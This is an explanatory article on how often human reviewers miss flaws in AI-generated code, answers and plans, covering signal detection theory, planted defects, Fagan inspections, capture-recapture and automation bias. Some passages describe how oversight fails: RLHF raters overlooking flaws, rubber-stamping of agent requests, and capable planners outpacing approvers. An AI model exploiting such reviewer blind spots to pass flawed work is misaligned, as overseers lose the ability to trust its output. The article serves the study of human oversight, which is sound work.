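# How well people detect flaws in AI-generated code, answers and plans

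## What counts as missing a flaw, and how it is measured

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. The output may be a code patch, an answer to a medical question, a summary of a long report or a project plan. Reviewers can rarely check all of it, since that would often take as long as doing the work themselves. Governments and companies still rely on this step. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe that the European Union's AI Act treats human oversight as a main way of reducing risk, and that chatbot companies tell users to double-check answers, but that the tools for doing so are mostly missing. The question is how often reviewers accept bad output.

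Much of the recent work concerns agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out a task in many steps, for instance by editing files or using a browser. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who are shown intermediate actions faster than they can meaningfully read them and end up approving one request after another to keep the work moving.

Many of these systems have also gone through preference training, in which developers train a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of people's judgements, rate highly. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A flaw that the raters overlook does not lower the score, so the flaws people miss matter during training as well as after it.

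People's ability to detect flaws matters most in proposals where they approve plans they could not have made themselves. In what Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, calls an "open agency", several generative models propose competing plans for a goal that people have set, other systems criticise and compare the plans, and separate agents carry out the chosen one in bounded steps, with budgets and monitoring. In Drexler's later synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, humans choose among the plans, while AI advisers identify problems and clarify trade-offs. The rival critics and limited tasks are meant to provide safety without anyone having to trust any single component. But Drexler also notes that an arbitrarily capable model could fill any of the roles. The planner may therefore understand its plan far better than the people who approve it. davidad drafted a scheme under the same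 name in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, and added in March 2024 that the Safeguarded AI programme had largely overtaken the draft, though the newer scheme still counts as an open agency architecture. If human approvers miss most of the flaws in such plans, their approval adds little, and the AI critics have to catch those flaws.

### Flaws and ground truth

A flaw is a property of an output that makes it wrong, unsafe or unfit for its stated purpose, whether or not anyone notices. To count missed flaws, researchers need ground truth, an independent record of which outputs are flawed. For a small program, a thorough set of tests can supply it. For other outputs, researchers must first decide what counts as a flaw. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, point out that measuring how well people detect unfair outputs requires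 choosing a standard of fairness. Ground truth is also hard to get for plans, because a rejected plan never runs and nobody learns how it would have turned out.

The simplest way for researchers to know where the flaws are is to insert them on purpose. These are called planted flaws, or seeded defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short Python tasks and a coding agent that sometimes delivered wrong code that still passed all the visible checks. This kind of flaw is called a silent defect. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

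However, the results depend a good deal on which flaws are planted. Participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the billing task and 8% in another, a gap that had not appeared in piloting. An average over such tasks therefore reflects the choice of flaws about as much as it reflects the participants. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how well job candidates work with AI. To make the choice of flaws less arbitrary, the designers plant kinds of error that earlier studies had found in machine-written summaries, such as claims the source doesn't support and omissions of relevant content. Ordinary code inserts these errors after the model has replied, because the model refused to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials when told to.

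A natural flaw, by contrast, arose when the AI produced the output. Natural flaws are more realistic, but someone has to find them before reviewers can be scored on them. If the experts who compiled the ground truth missed a flaw, they recorded the output as sound. A reviewer who spots the flaw is then marked down for a false alarm, and reviewers who also miss it are not penalized. Engineers have methods for estimating how many defects remain undiscovered, and few experiments on AI output can assume that the number is zero.

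### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and base rate

The detection rate is the share of flawed outputs, or of individual flaws, that reviewers catch. The miss rate is one minus the detection rate. The unit makes a large difference. If a reviewer finds one of five errors in a report and sends it back, the detection rate is 100% counted by outputs and 20% counted by flaws. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that reviewers wrongly reject, and the base rate is the share of all outputs that are flawed before review.

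A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, since someone who rejects everything catches every flaw. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives an example from memory testing. People see 25 faces, then see the same 25 again and are asked whether they recognize each one. Someone who answers yes every time gets full marks, whether their memory is superb or absent. To distinguish the two, the test must also include new faces. Wixted calls it a surprisingly common mistake to test only one kind of item and report the accuracy. Studies of review make the same mistake if they give people only flawed outputs. Peh and colleagues note that scoring only the errors caught rewards suspicion, so they put true but surprising statements next to the planted errors and require candidates to leave the true statements alone.

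When the flaw is the thing to detect, accepting a flawed output is a miss, but some papers call it a "false alarm" or "false positive". *GeoContext* (2026), a test of how well AI models judge claims about location, treats the true claim as the thing to detect, so a "false alarm" there is a false claim that the model accepts. Some other papers on AI evaluation use "false positive" for a wrong output that somebody judged correct.

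Suppose a planner submits 100 plans, of which 10 are flawed, a base rate of 10%. A reviewer who catches 40% of the flawed plans and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones will stop 4 flawed plans, but will also reject 9 sound ones. The other 6 flawed plans and 81 sound plans are approved, so review has cut the flawed share from 10% to 6.9% (6 of 87).

That reviewer made the correct decision on 85 of the 100 plans, fewer than the 90 that someone would get right by approving every plan unread.

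The base rate of flaws also affects what share of rejections are mistaken, apart from its effect on a person's attention. If the same reviewer checks 1,000 plans, 10 of them flawed, the reviewer still stops 4 flawed plans but now also rejects 99 sound ones, so about 25 out of 26 rejections are mistakes. Anyone who has to deal with those rejections will soon be tempted to approve the plans without checking them.

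### Signal detection theory

Psychologists and statisticians worked out the modern form of signal detection theory in the early 1950s, to separate how well a person can tell two things apart from how ready that person is to say yes. Langer and colleagues propose it as a framework for human oversight of AI. Imagine that each output leaves the reviewer with some impression of wrongness. Sound outputs mostly leave a weak impression and flawed ones a stronger one, but the two overlap, since a correct program can look odd and a broken one can look tidy. The reviewer picks a criterion, a strength of impression above which to reject. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations:

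d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the reviewer of the 100 plans, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.03. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer rejects flawed and sound outputs at the same rate, and so does no better than chance at telling them apart. The position of the criterion is c = −½[z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. For this reviewer c is 0.77, and a positive value indicates a leaning towards approval.

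Wixted's example of two imaginary participants shows why skill should be measured separately from willingness to reject. Translated into review, one catches 84% of flaws with 16% false alarms, and the other catches 98% with 50% false alarms. On a test with equal numbers of flawed and sound items, they get 84% and 74% of their decisions right, which looks like a difference in skill. But both have a d′ of about 2.0, meaning they distinguish flawed from sound items about equally well, and the second is just more willing to reject.

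The table applies this to the 100 plans. The counts are averages, hence the decimals.

| Reviewer | Flawed plans caught (of 10) | Sound plans rejected (of 90) | Plans approved | Flawed share of approved plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| The reviewer above, d′ = 1.03 | 4 | 9 | 87 | 6.9% |
| Same d′, more suspicious | 8 | 38.3 | 53.7 | 3.7% |
| d′ = 2.0, 10% false alarms | 7.6 | 9 | 83.4 | 2.8% |
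| Rejects everything | 10 | 90 | 0 | none approved |

If telling the reviewer to be more careful only shifts their criterion, so that they call more plans flawed, they catch twice as many flawed plans but reject 38 sound ones. A reviewer whose sensitivity improves, meaning they get better at telling flawed plans from sound ones, catches nearly as many flawed plans and rejects only nine sound ones. Detection rates alone don't show which of these changes a study has produced.

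Where should the criterion sit? Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the choice with the highest expected value. The reviewer should reject when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a flawed output as from a sound one, with

β* = (share sound ÷ share flawed) × (V<sub>approve</sub> + C<sub>false alarm</sub>) ÷ (V<sub>catch</sub> + C<sub>miss</sub>)

where V stands for the value of a correct decision and C for the cost of a wrong one. With 10 flawed plans in 100, the first term is 9. If the stakes on the two sides are equal, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.03 ought to demand evidence of nine to one, and would then catch about 5% of the flawed plans. Near-automatic approval is the rational policy for someone who sees that poorly and stands to lose as much from a needless rejection as from a miss. If the stakes on the flawed side are nine times as high, β* falls to 1,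 and the same reviewer should catch 7 of the 10 and reject 27 sound plans along the way.

Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong. Peh and colleagues model it as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. That covers some cases, but a reviewer with a well-placed criterion and poor sensitivity will also accept many wrong outputs, and advice about trust won't help that reviewer.

The formula for d′ assumes that people's impressions of sound outputs vary as much as their impressions of flawed ones. This is often untrue of real data, and for practical purposes Wixted recommends the area under the curve that plots detection rates against false-alarm rates as the criterion changes. That measure doesn't need the assumption. Small experiments can also produce rates of 0% or 100%, where z has no finite value. The usual fix treats a perfect score on 25 items as 98%, because the true rate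 is assumed to lie between 24 out of 25 and 100%.

There is also an older dispute about whether evidence comes in degrees. On a rival account, reviewers either find the flaw or guess. This fits a programmer who runs a test and gets the wrong total, because that is more than a strong impression that the code is wrong. If the account is right, the share of flaws reviewers actually find is (detection rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate). In the example, that share is one third, and the rest of the 40% are lucky rejections. Wixted objects that people's confidence is graded, which fits continuous evidence better. That seems right for memory of faces. Checking code probably involves both kinds of evidence, and there d′ is safer as a way to compare reviewers than as a theory of how they think.

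### Not looking, not seeing and misjudging

People can miss a flaw in different ways, but studies often report all misses as one number. Radiologists distinguished between these kinds of miss early. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, describe an experiment in which Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked clinicians' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of the misses, the clinician's eyes never landed on the nodule. In 25%, they landed on it only briefly. In the remaining 45%, the clinician looked at it for a long time or came back to it, but still did not report it. The clinician had therefore not looked at the nodule, had looked but not seen it, or had seen it and misjudged it, though how long the eyes rest on a place is only a proxy for what the person made of it. Other studies have found similar proportions.

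People can look directly at even a very unusual object without noticing it. In another experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla into a stack of lung scans, and 20 of 24 radiologists failed to notice it, although their eyes rested on it for a third of a second on average. They were searching for small, round, white nodules, which look nothing like a gorilla.

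Dissanayake and colleagues similarly traced 71 attempts at tasks where AI-written code had a silent defect. The defect remained at the end of 43 attempts, and in 34 of those the participant never obtained evidence that could expose it. Six of the 34 relied only on the supplied checks, 23 went no further than a generic step, such as rerunning the given example or asking the agent to check its own code, and five tested a plausible but unrelated risk. In the billing task, for instance, testing a cancelled charge would not expose the defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should have been zero and was not. This is close to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself, though many of these participants believed they were looking. In 79% of the failed attempts, participants rated their confidence in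 the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In five further attempts, participants had a result on screen that pointed to the flaw but did not recognise what it implied. The logs don't show whether they overlooked the number or explained it away. The logs also don't record silent reading, so some of the 34 may have looked directly at the faulty line. In the last four attempts, participants detected the defect but failed to repair it. The detection rate in this experiment is therefore 39% if a catch requires a repair and 45% if it does not.

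The two kinds of miss also call for different remedies. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they dealt with and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. More time, or a list of requirements still untested, may well help someone who never reached the flaw, but it helps much less when a reviewer has read the line about refunds twice and thinks it is correct.

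## Planted defects and code inspection before AI, 1972 to 2022

In the 1970s, software engineers began to measure how many defects programmers caught when they checked one another's code. The reviewers had to find what was wrong with a program someone else had written, which is much the same job as reviewing AI output, so the results give a baseline for judging how well people do that.

### Fagan's inspections

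*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a procedure that hundreds of programmers had already tried at IBM and elsewhere. A team inspects the detailed design before anyone codes it, then inspects the code after the first clean compilation but before anyone tests it. Fagan recommends a team of four: the designer, the coder, a tester and a moderator, who preferably comes from an unrelated project. They work through five operations.

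1. In the overview, the team learns about the program as a whole. A code inspection can skip this.
2. In preparation, each member studies the documents alone, along with lists of the errors that recent inspections found most often and the clues that give them away. One clue in code is a branch that tests for X = ON where it should test for X = OFF.
3. In the inspection meeting, a reader, usually the coder, paraphrases the program, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once. When someone spots an error, the moderator records its type and severity, and the team moves on without hunting for a solution.
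4. In rework, the designer or coder fixes the errors.
5. In the follow-up, the moderator checks that nothing is left unresolved. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

Code inspection is slow. For systems code, Fagan allows for 125 lines an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting, in sessions of no more than two hours because teams find fewer errors after that. At those rates, a team of four spends nearly 60 person-hours on a thousand lines before anyone fixes the errors.

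Fagan measured success by "error detection efficiency", the percentage of a product's errors that an inspection finds, which is the detection rate counted by flaws. The highest figure comes from a COBOL program of 4,439 statements that two programmers wrote at the insurance company Aetna in 1975. Inspections of the design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements, and unit testing and preparation for the acceptance test found another 8. The acceptance test and six months of use revealed no more, so Fagan credited the inspections with 82% of the errors. In one systems-programming case, the share was about two thirds.

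These figures are probably too high, because an error that nobody found within six months of use doesn't count as a miss. The 82% is also the combined result of two inspections by teams of three to five people. Four people who each independently caught 35% of the errors would together catch 82%. If colleagues tend to miss the same errors, each would have to catch more than 35% to match that, but the team's figure would still overstate what one person catches in one reading. Fagan gives no false-alarm rate.

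The more useful comparison is with a less formal "walk-through", in which the team only talked through the code. In an IBM study, inspected code showed 38% fewer errors in later testing than code reviewed this way. Fagan thought that telling people to find errors was not enough, and that someone had to teach or prompt them. The lists of common errors were meant to do this, but the IBM comparison can't separate their effect from that of the rest of the procedure.

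### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Fagan had to wait six months to find out roughly how many errors there had been. Harlan Mills, also at IBM, had proposed a way to estimate the number straight away. As Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, explains, Mills's 1972 report suggested that one member of a test team plant a known number of flaws in the program before the others search it. This is error seeding. If planted and natural flaws are equally easy to find, the searchers should find the same share of each. With S planted flaws, of which they find s, and n natural flaws found along the way, the estimated total of natural flaws is

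N = nS ÷ s

Suppose someone plants 50 flaws in a program, and reviewers find 20 of them, or 40%. They also find 12 natural flaws. If those 12 are also 40% of all the natural flaws, the program had 30 natural flaws (12 × 50 ÷ 20), and 18 are still hidden.

Planted flaws can also test a claim that a program has no natural flaws. Reviewers search until they have found every planted flaw. If they find no natural flaw by then, confidence in the claim is S ÷ (S + 1), where S is the number of planted flaws. With 10 planted flaws, confidence is 91%, because a single natural flaw, no harder to find than the others, would have a 1 in 11 chance of turning up last. Pfleeger calculates that a contract demanding 98% confidence would require 49 planted flaws. The percentage is the probability that the search would have exposed a false claim, not the probability that the program is free of flaws, as Pfleeger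 reads it.

Both calculations are inaccurate if natural flaws are harder to find than planted ones. If the program really has 60 natural flaws, and reviewers catch only 20% of those but 40% of the planted ones, they still find 20 planted and 12 natural flaws. The estimate is still 30, half the true number, and nobody could detect the error from the counts alone. On average, the estimate is roughly the true number multiplied by the detection rate for natural flaws and divided by the rate for planted ones.

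It is hard to make planted flaws resemble natural ones that nobody has found yet. Pfleeger suggests using records from similar past projects, where they exist. Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones, which would make Mills's estimate too high. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) drew 5,000 random test suites for each of eight C programs. One program, from the European Space Agency, had 38 real faults. For the other seven, people had planted faults by hand and tried to make them realistic. The hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than the real ones. But all the real faults came from one program, and the study measured detection by automated tests. A fault that few tests trigger may still be obvious to someone reading the code.

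Another method, capture-recapture, estimates the number of flaws in a program without planting any. It comes from wildlife biology, where researchers estimate the size of an animal population by tagging and releasing some animals, then counting how many in a second catch carry tags. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits M. Hyman with proposing the same for programs. Two people debug a program independently, and the flaws that the first person finds count as tagged. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates the method's introduction into software inspection to 1992.

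Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The first reviewer found 6 of the second reviewer's 10, which suggests a detection rate of 60%. If the first reviewer's 12 flaws are 60% of the total, the total is 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6). The two reviewers found 16 different flaws between them, so about four remain undetected. The estimated total is quite unstable with numbers this small. It would be 24 if they had 5 flaws in common, and about 17 if they had 7.

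If there were also 20 subtle flaws that neither reviewer could notice, their lists would stay the same and the estimate would still be 20, but the true total would be 40. According to the Air Force report, when some flaws are much harder to find than others, the method in effect counts only the easier ones. The estimate is also too low, though by less, when the same flaws are hard but not impossible for both reviewers to find. Their lists then overlap more than they would by chance, so each reviewer seems to have caught a larger share of the total than they did. Reviewers who use different techniques may overlap less than expected, which raises the estimate.

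In tests, the method's main problem has been underestimating the number of defects. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the underestimation was substantial. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the estimates were low and that software doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions. They proposed correcting the estimates with a factor based on experience. Researchers had mostly evaluated the method on documents with a known number of defects, so Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, used requirements documents from a student project that contained naturally occurring defects.

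These methods are of limited use for checking AI output. Often only one person reviews it, so there is no overlap between reviewers' findings to count. Adding a second reviewer doesn't help much with silent defects if the same passing tests reassure both.

### Experiments with known flaws

Researchers who plant flaws in programs or requirements documents for an experiment know how many there are. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1987), Basili and Selby asked 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students to look for faults in four small programs. They used three methods: reading the code and working out, piece by piece, what it did; testing the program against its specification; and writing tests until every statement had run.

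The professionals found the most faults by reading. The students' results were less clear: in one group, reading and testing against the specification did equally well, and in another there was no difference among the three methods. The number of faults found also depended on the program. Still, for professionals who read systematically, reading was at least as good as running the code for finding faults. This is relevant to plans, which people often have to judge before anyone can carry them out.

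In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (1995), Porter, Votta and Basili compared three ways of reading requirements documents. They had 48 graduate students work in teams of three. Some students read however they liked, some used a checklist, and others followed a "scenario", a procedure for finding one class of fault, with a different class for each member of the team. Students with scenarios found more faults than the others, and those with checklists did no better than those who read however they liked.

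The same experiment cast doubt on the value of Fagan's meetings. Teams found some new faults when they met, but they failed to report about as many that members had found on their own. A column in Communications of the ACM describes several studies that question whether inspectors need to meet at all, and a literature survey that found meetings delayed projects by two weeks on average. Fagan had reported that teams found far more errors in the meeting than in preparation, but his inspectors prepared in order to understand the program and left most of the search for the meeting. When inspectors search on their own beforehand, fewer errors remain to be found in the meeting.

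In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues tested how well people find security flaws in conditions closer to ordinary freelance work. They hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't reliably more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so they may have differed in how readily they reported a flaw as well as in how well they could tell real flaws from false ones.

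Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether instructions help reviewers find vulnerabilities. Their 150 participants, most of them software engineers, reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. The researchers had planted two vulnerabilities. When a database query failed, the program wrote the query to a log file, including personal details. It also protected passwords with the MD5 algorithm, which security specialists have long known to be weak. One group received no special instructions. The other three were told to look for security problems, and two of those also had to work through a checklist.

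| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logging flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, plus a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, plus 7 items relevant to this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Of the reviewers without instructions, 24% found at least one of the flaws, against 72% of the others. The instruction therefore made success about three times as likely, which is a very large effect for a sentence or two. The paper's figure of "eight times" is a ratio of odds. The checklists added little or nothing, even though the shorter one contained only items relevant to the code, but with about 40 people in a group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Earlier experiments on checklists had mixed results. In one that Braz and colleagues cite, students with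 a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms, and in another the checklist made no significant difference.

Of the 117 reviewers told to look for security problems, 43 found both flaws, 41 found one and 33 found neither. If finding one flaw were unrelated to finding the other, only about 34 would have found both. So some reviewers seem to have been better at finding flaws than others, or at least to have tried harder.

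After the review, the researchers showed participants the flaws and asked why they had missed them. Among those without instructions, the most common explanation for missing the logging flaw was that they had focused on something other than security. For MD5, it was a lack of knowledge or experience. An instruction can redirect reviewers' attention, but they still need to know that an algorithm is weak. One participant with a checklist had considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice. Participants gave these explanations after seeing the answers, so they may be partly guesswork, but they fit the distinction between not looking for a flaw and misjudging it.

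The experiment provides less evidence about the instruction's drawbacks. Everyone received the same flawed code, so there is no false-alarm rate for sound programs. The researchers had also tried to remove every problem except the two vulnerabilities, so the experiment could not show whether looking for security flaws made reviewers pay less attention to ordinary bugs. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 dropped out before the end, and those who remained were probably more diligent than the average reviewer.

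### Everyday code review

Most companies have replaced Fagan's inspections with a lighter process, in which a programmer submits a change through an online tool and colleagues read it and leave comments when they have time. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied this practice at Microsoft. Finding defects was a main reason for doing reviews, but the comments were mostly about style, small improvements and what the author had intended, according to the summary of their findings in *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), which argues for giving code review to AI agents. Czerwonka and colleagues (2015), also at Microsoft, concluded that reviews rarely caught deep logic errors and were mainly valuable for sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable.

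Comment counts don't measure what share of the flaws reviewers caught, though. Programmers often test a change before they submit it, so there may have been few serious flaws left to find. But the field studies are consistent with the 2022 experiment, where several of the reviewers given no instructions said they had been looking at other things, and one had been reading for structure and readability.

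By 2021, there was good reason to believe that reviewers catch only some flaws, that they vary widely, and that they do better when told what to look for. That year, Braz and colleagues tested the last point by asking developers to review a change before and after a warning. Many developers initially missed a common and easily detected vulnerability. When the researchers told them that the code contained a vulnerability, a substantial share of those who had missed it found it. Outside an experiment, reviewers rarely get such a warning, because whoever gave it would already have to know about the flaw.

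## People monitoring reliable machines, 1983 to 2020

Psychologists found that people are bad at supervising machines such as autopilots and automated chemical plants, partly because the machines are so reliable. A supervisor may wait months for a fault, whereas programmers who review a colleague's code usually expect to find something wrong with it.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how designers give routine control to a computer because they consider people unreliable, then leave operators the tasks the designers couldn't automate. Those tasks are mostly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.

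People are poor at monitoring machines that rarely fail. Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but someone still has to notice when an alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

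Automation also removes the practice operators need to take over. When they only watch, their skills fade and they lose track of what the process is doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for its current state, but someone responding to a sudden fault has no time for that. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which later generations would not have. The most successful systems might therefore need the most operator training, because operators get so little practice on the job.

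Monitoring is also difficult when the computer makes better decisions than the operator. The operator can't check its reasoning in real time, and can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable. But if the plant's owners installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for accepting one decision and rejecting another. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". People who approve plans from a much more capable planner would be in a similar position.

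Bainbridge suggested making the computer use methods and a speed that operators can follow, even if this is less efficient. Automatic systems should also fail obviously. A controller that keeps compensating for a developing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it, much as passing tests hide a silent defect.

Bainbridge's paper contains no new experiment, and its claim about later generations would take decades to test. Mitchell and colleagues now make the same argument about AI agents. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were getting rusty, which fits Bainbridge's argument but is only a self-report.

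### Errors of omission and commission

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the first direct comparison of people doing the same monitoring task with and without an automated aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

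The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers had told participants that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and map were always right. Missing an event because the aid did not announce it is called an error of omission, and following its wrong instructions is called an error of commission.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
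|---|---|---|
| Six that the aid failed to announce | 41% missed | 3% missed |
| Six for which the aid gave wrong instructions | 65% followed the instructions | No instructions to follow |
| The other 88 | 94% correct | 82% correct |
| All 100 | 89% correct | 84% correct |

The 3% makes detection look slightly better than it was, because the researchers counted any response to the six unannounced events as a catch, even pressing the wrong button. For the other 88 events, they required the right button. They used the same scoring rules for both groups, so the scoring can't explain the gap between 3% and 41%.

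The aid still helped overall. People using it gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. If people behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would stop helping overall once it failed on roughly a fifth of events.

On average, participants underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. But those who felt they could hand over responsibility to it made more errors of both kinds. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" partly because it suggests a single cause, too much trust, when several mechanisms can produce the same error and training people to trust less won't address all of them.

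Professional pilots made errors of commission too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, although they later said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. So a reviewer may sincerely describe a careful procedure and still not follow it.

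In these experiments, people could catch the aid's mistakes by glancing at another instrument. A reviewer of AI-written code usually has no instrument that is always right, and checking may take an hour. But the students also had to steer with a joystick while they monitored, which would have made even a glance harder.

Skitka's team then tested several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and others in pairs. Across all conditions, participants missed 31% of the unannounced events and followed 54% of the wrong instructions. Adding a co-pilot made no difference, although the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve. Displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction didn't help, nor did telling participants that they must verify. Explaining the two kinds of error did reduce the share of wrong instructions participants followed, from 64% under ordinary training to 43%,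 but it had no effect on how many events they missed. This is plausible, because an instruction gives people an occasion to check, while nothing prompts them to look for an unannounced event.

### Complacency as a way of spending attention

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed these experiments and a separate line of research on complacency, in which people monitor automation poorly and so miss its failures. They argued that complacency appears when an automated task competes for attention with tasks people must do themselves. People attend to the tasks that seem to need it, which mostly works well if the automation rarely fails. In an earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people caught far fewer failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied, but they monitored it well when they had nothing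 else to do.

Parasuraman and Manzey argued that automation bias also depends partly on attention. Some people who follow wrong advice never look at the evidence against it, and others look but don't take it in. Similarly, eye tracking showed that radiologists sometimes missed nodules they had looked at directly.

They also concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that practice, training and instructions do not eliminate them. The second Skitka experiment fits this conclusion if it means that training can help but cannot remove the problem completely, since the best training produced a useful reduction of about a third in errors of commission. If complacency is a way of saving attention, it is hard to see how training could remove it without also reducing the workload.

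### Why people miss rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if searching is their only task. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for targets in cluttered displays somewhat like airport baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of displays did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence means how often targets appear.

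The main cause seems to be that people demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) found that the amount of evidence required (the criterion) changed with prevalence, but sensitivity (d′) did not. When targets were rare, people also gave up sooner on displays without one. Wolfe and Van Wert therefore proposed two thresholds, one for deciding that an item is a target and another for ending the search.

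*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and reached the same conclusion. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards "no target" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Sensitivity changed by 0.13, which was not statistically significant. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true shift may be smaller, since smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results. More than half of the eligible comparisons also lacked usable data.

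Some of this shift is reasonable, since the best criterion depends on the base rate. It is a mistake only if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as it does when the target is a cancer or a bomb.

Practising radiologists show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 showing cancer, into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Cancers still made up only 1% of the images, up from about 0.3%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read the same 100 images in one session, with cancer in half of them, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers the group had missed in the clinic, all six radiologists found the same seven, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

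False alarms rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the later session, but the rise was not statistically significant. Converting the average rates gives a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the later session, so a shift in the criterion may not explain the whole difference between the sessions. Both the setting and the prevalence had changed, and the researchers could not separate their effects.

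### Exceptions to the low-prevalence effect

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often saw a rare target but had already pressed the wrong key out of habit. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), they asked 20 volunteers to look for tools among other objects, and gave half the volunteers a key for correcting their previous answer.

| Displays with a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed, after corrections |
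|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When volunteers could correct their answers, prevalence no longer had a statistically significant effect. But each group had only ten people, and the miss rate still rose from 4% to 10% as targets became rarer, so a moderate effect could remain. The volunteers also spent less than three seconds on each display on average. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that slips made at that speed explain misses in radiology, where readers typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. The same doubt applies to careful code review, but less to someone approving an agent's requests one after another.

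They also pointed to a 2003 laboratory study in which Gur and colleagues found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. But that study measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which doesn't change when only the criterion moves. When Gur and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, as expected if their criterion had shifted.

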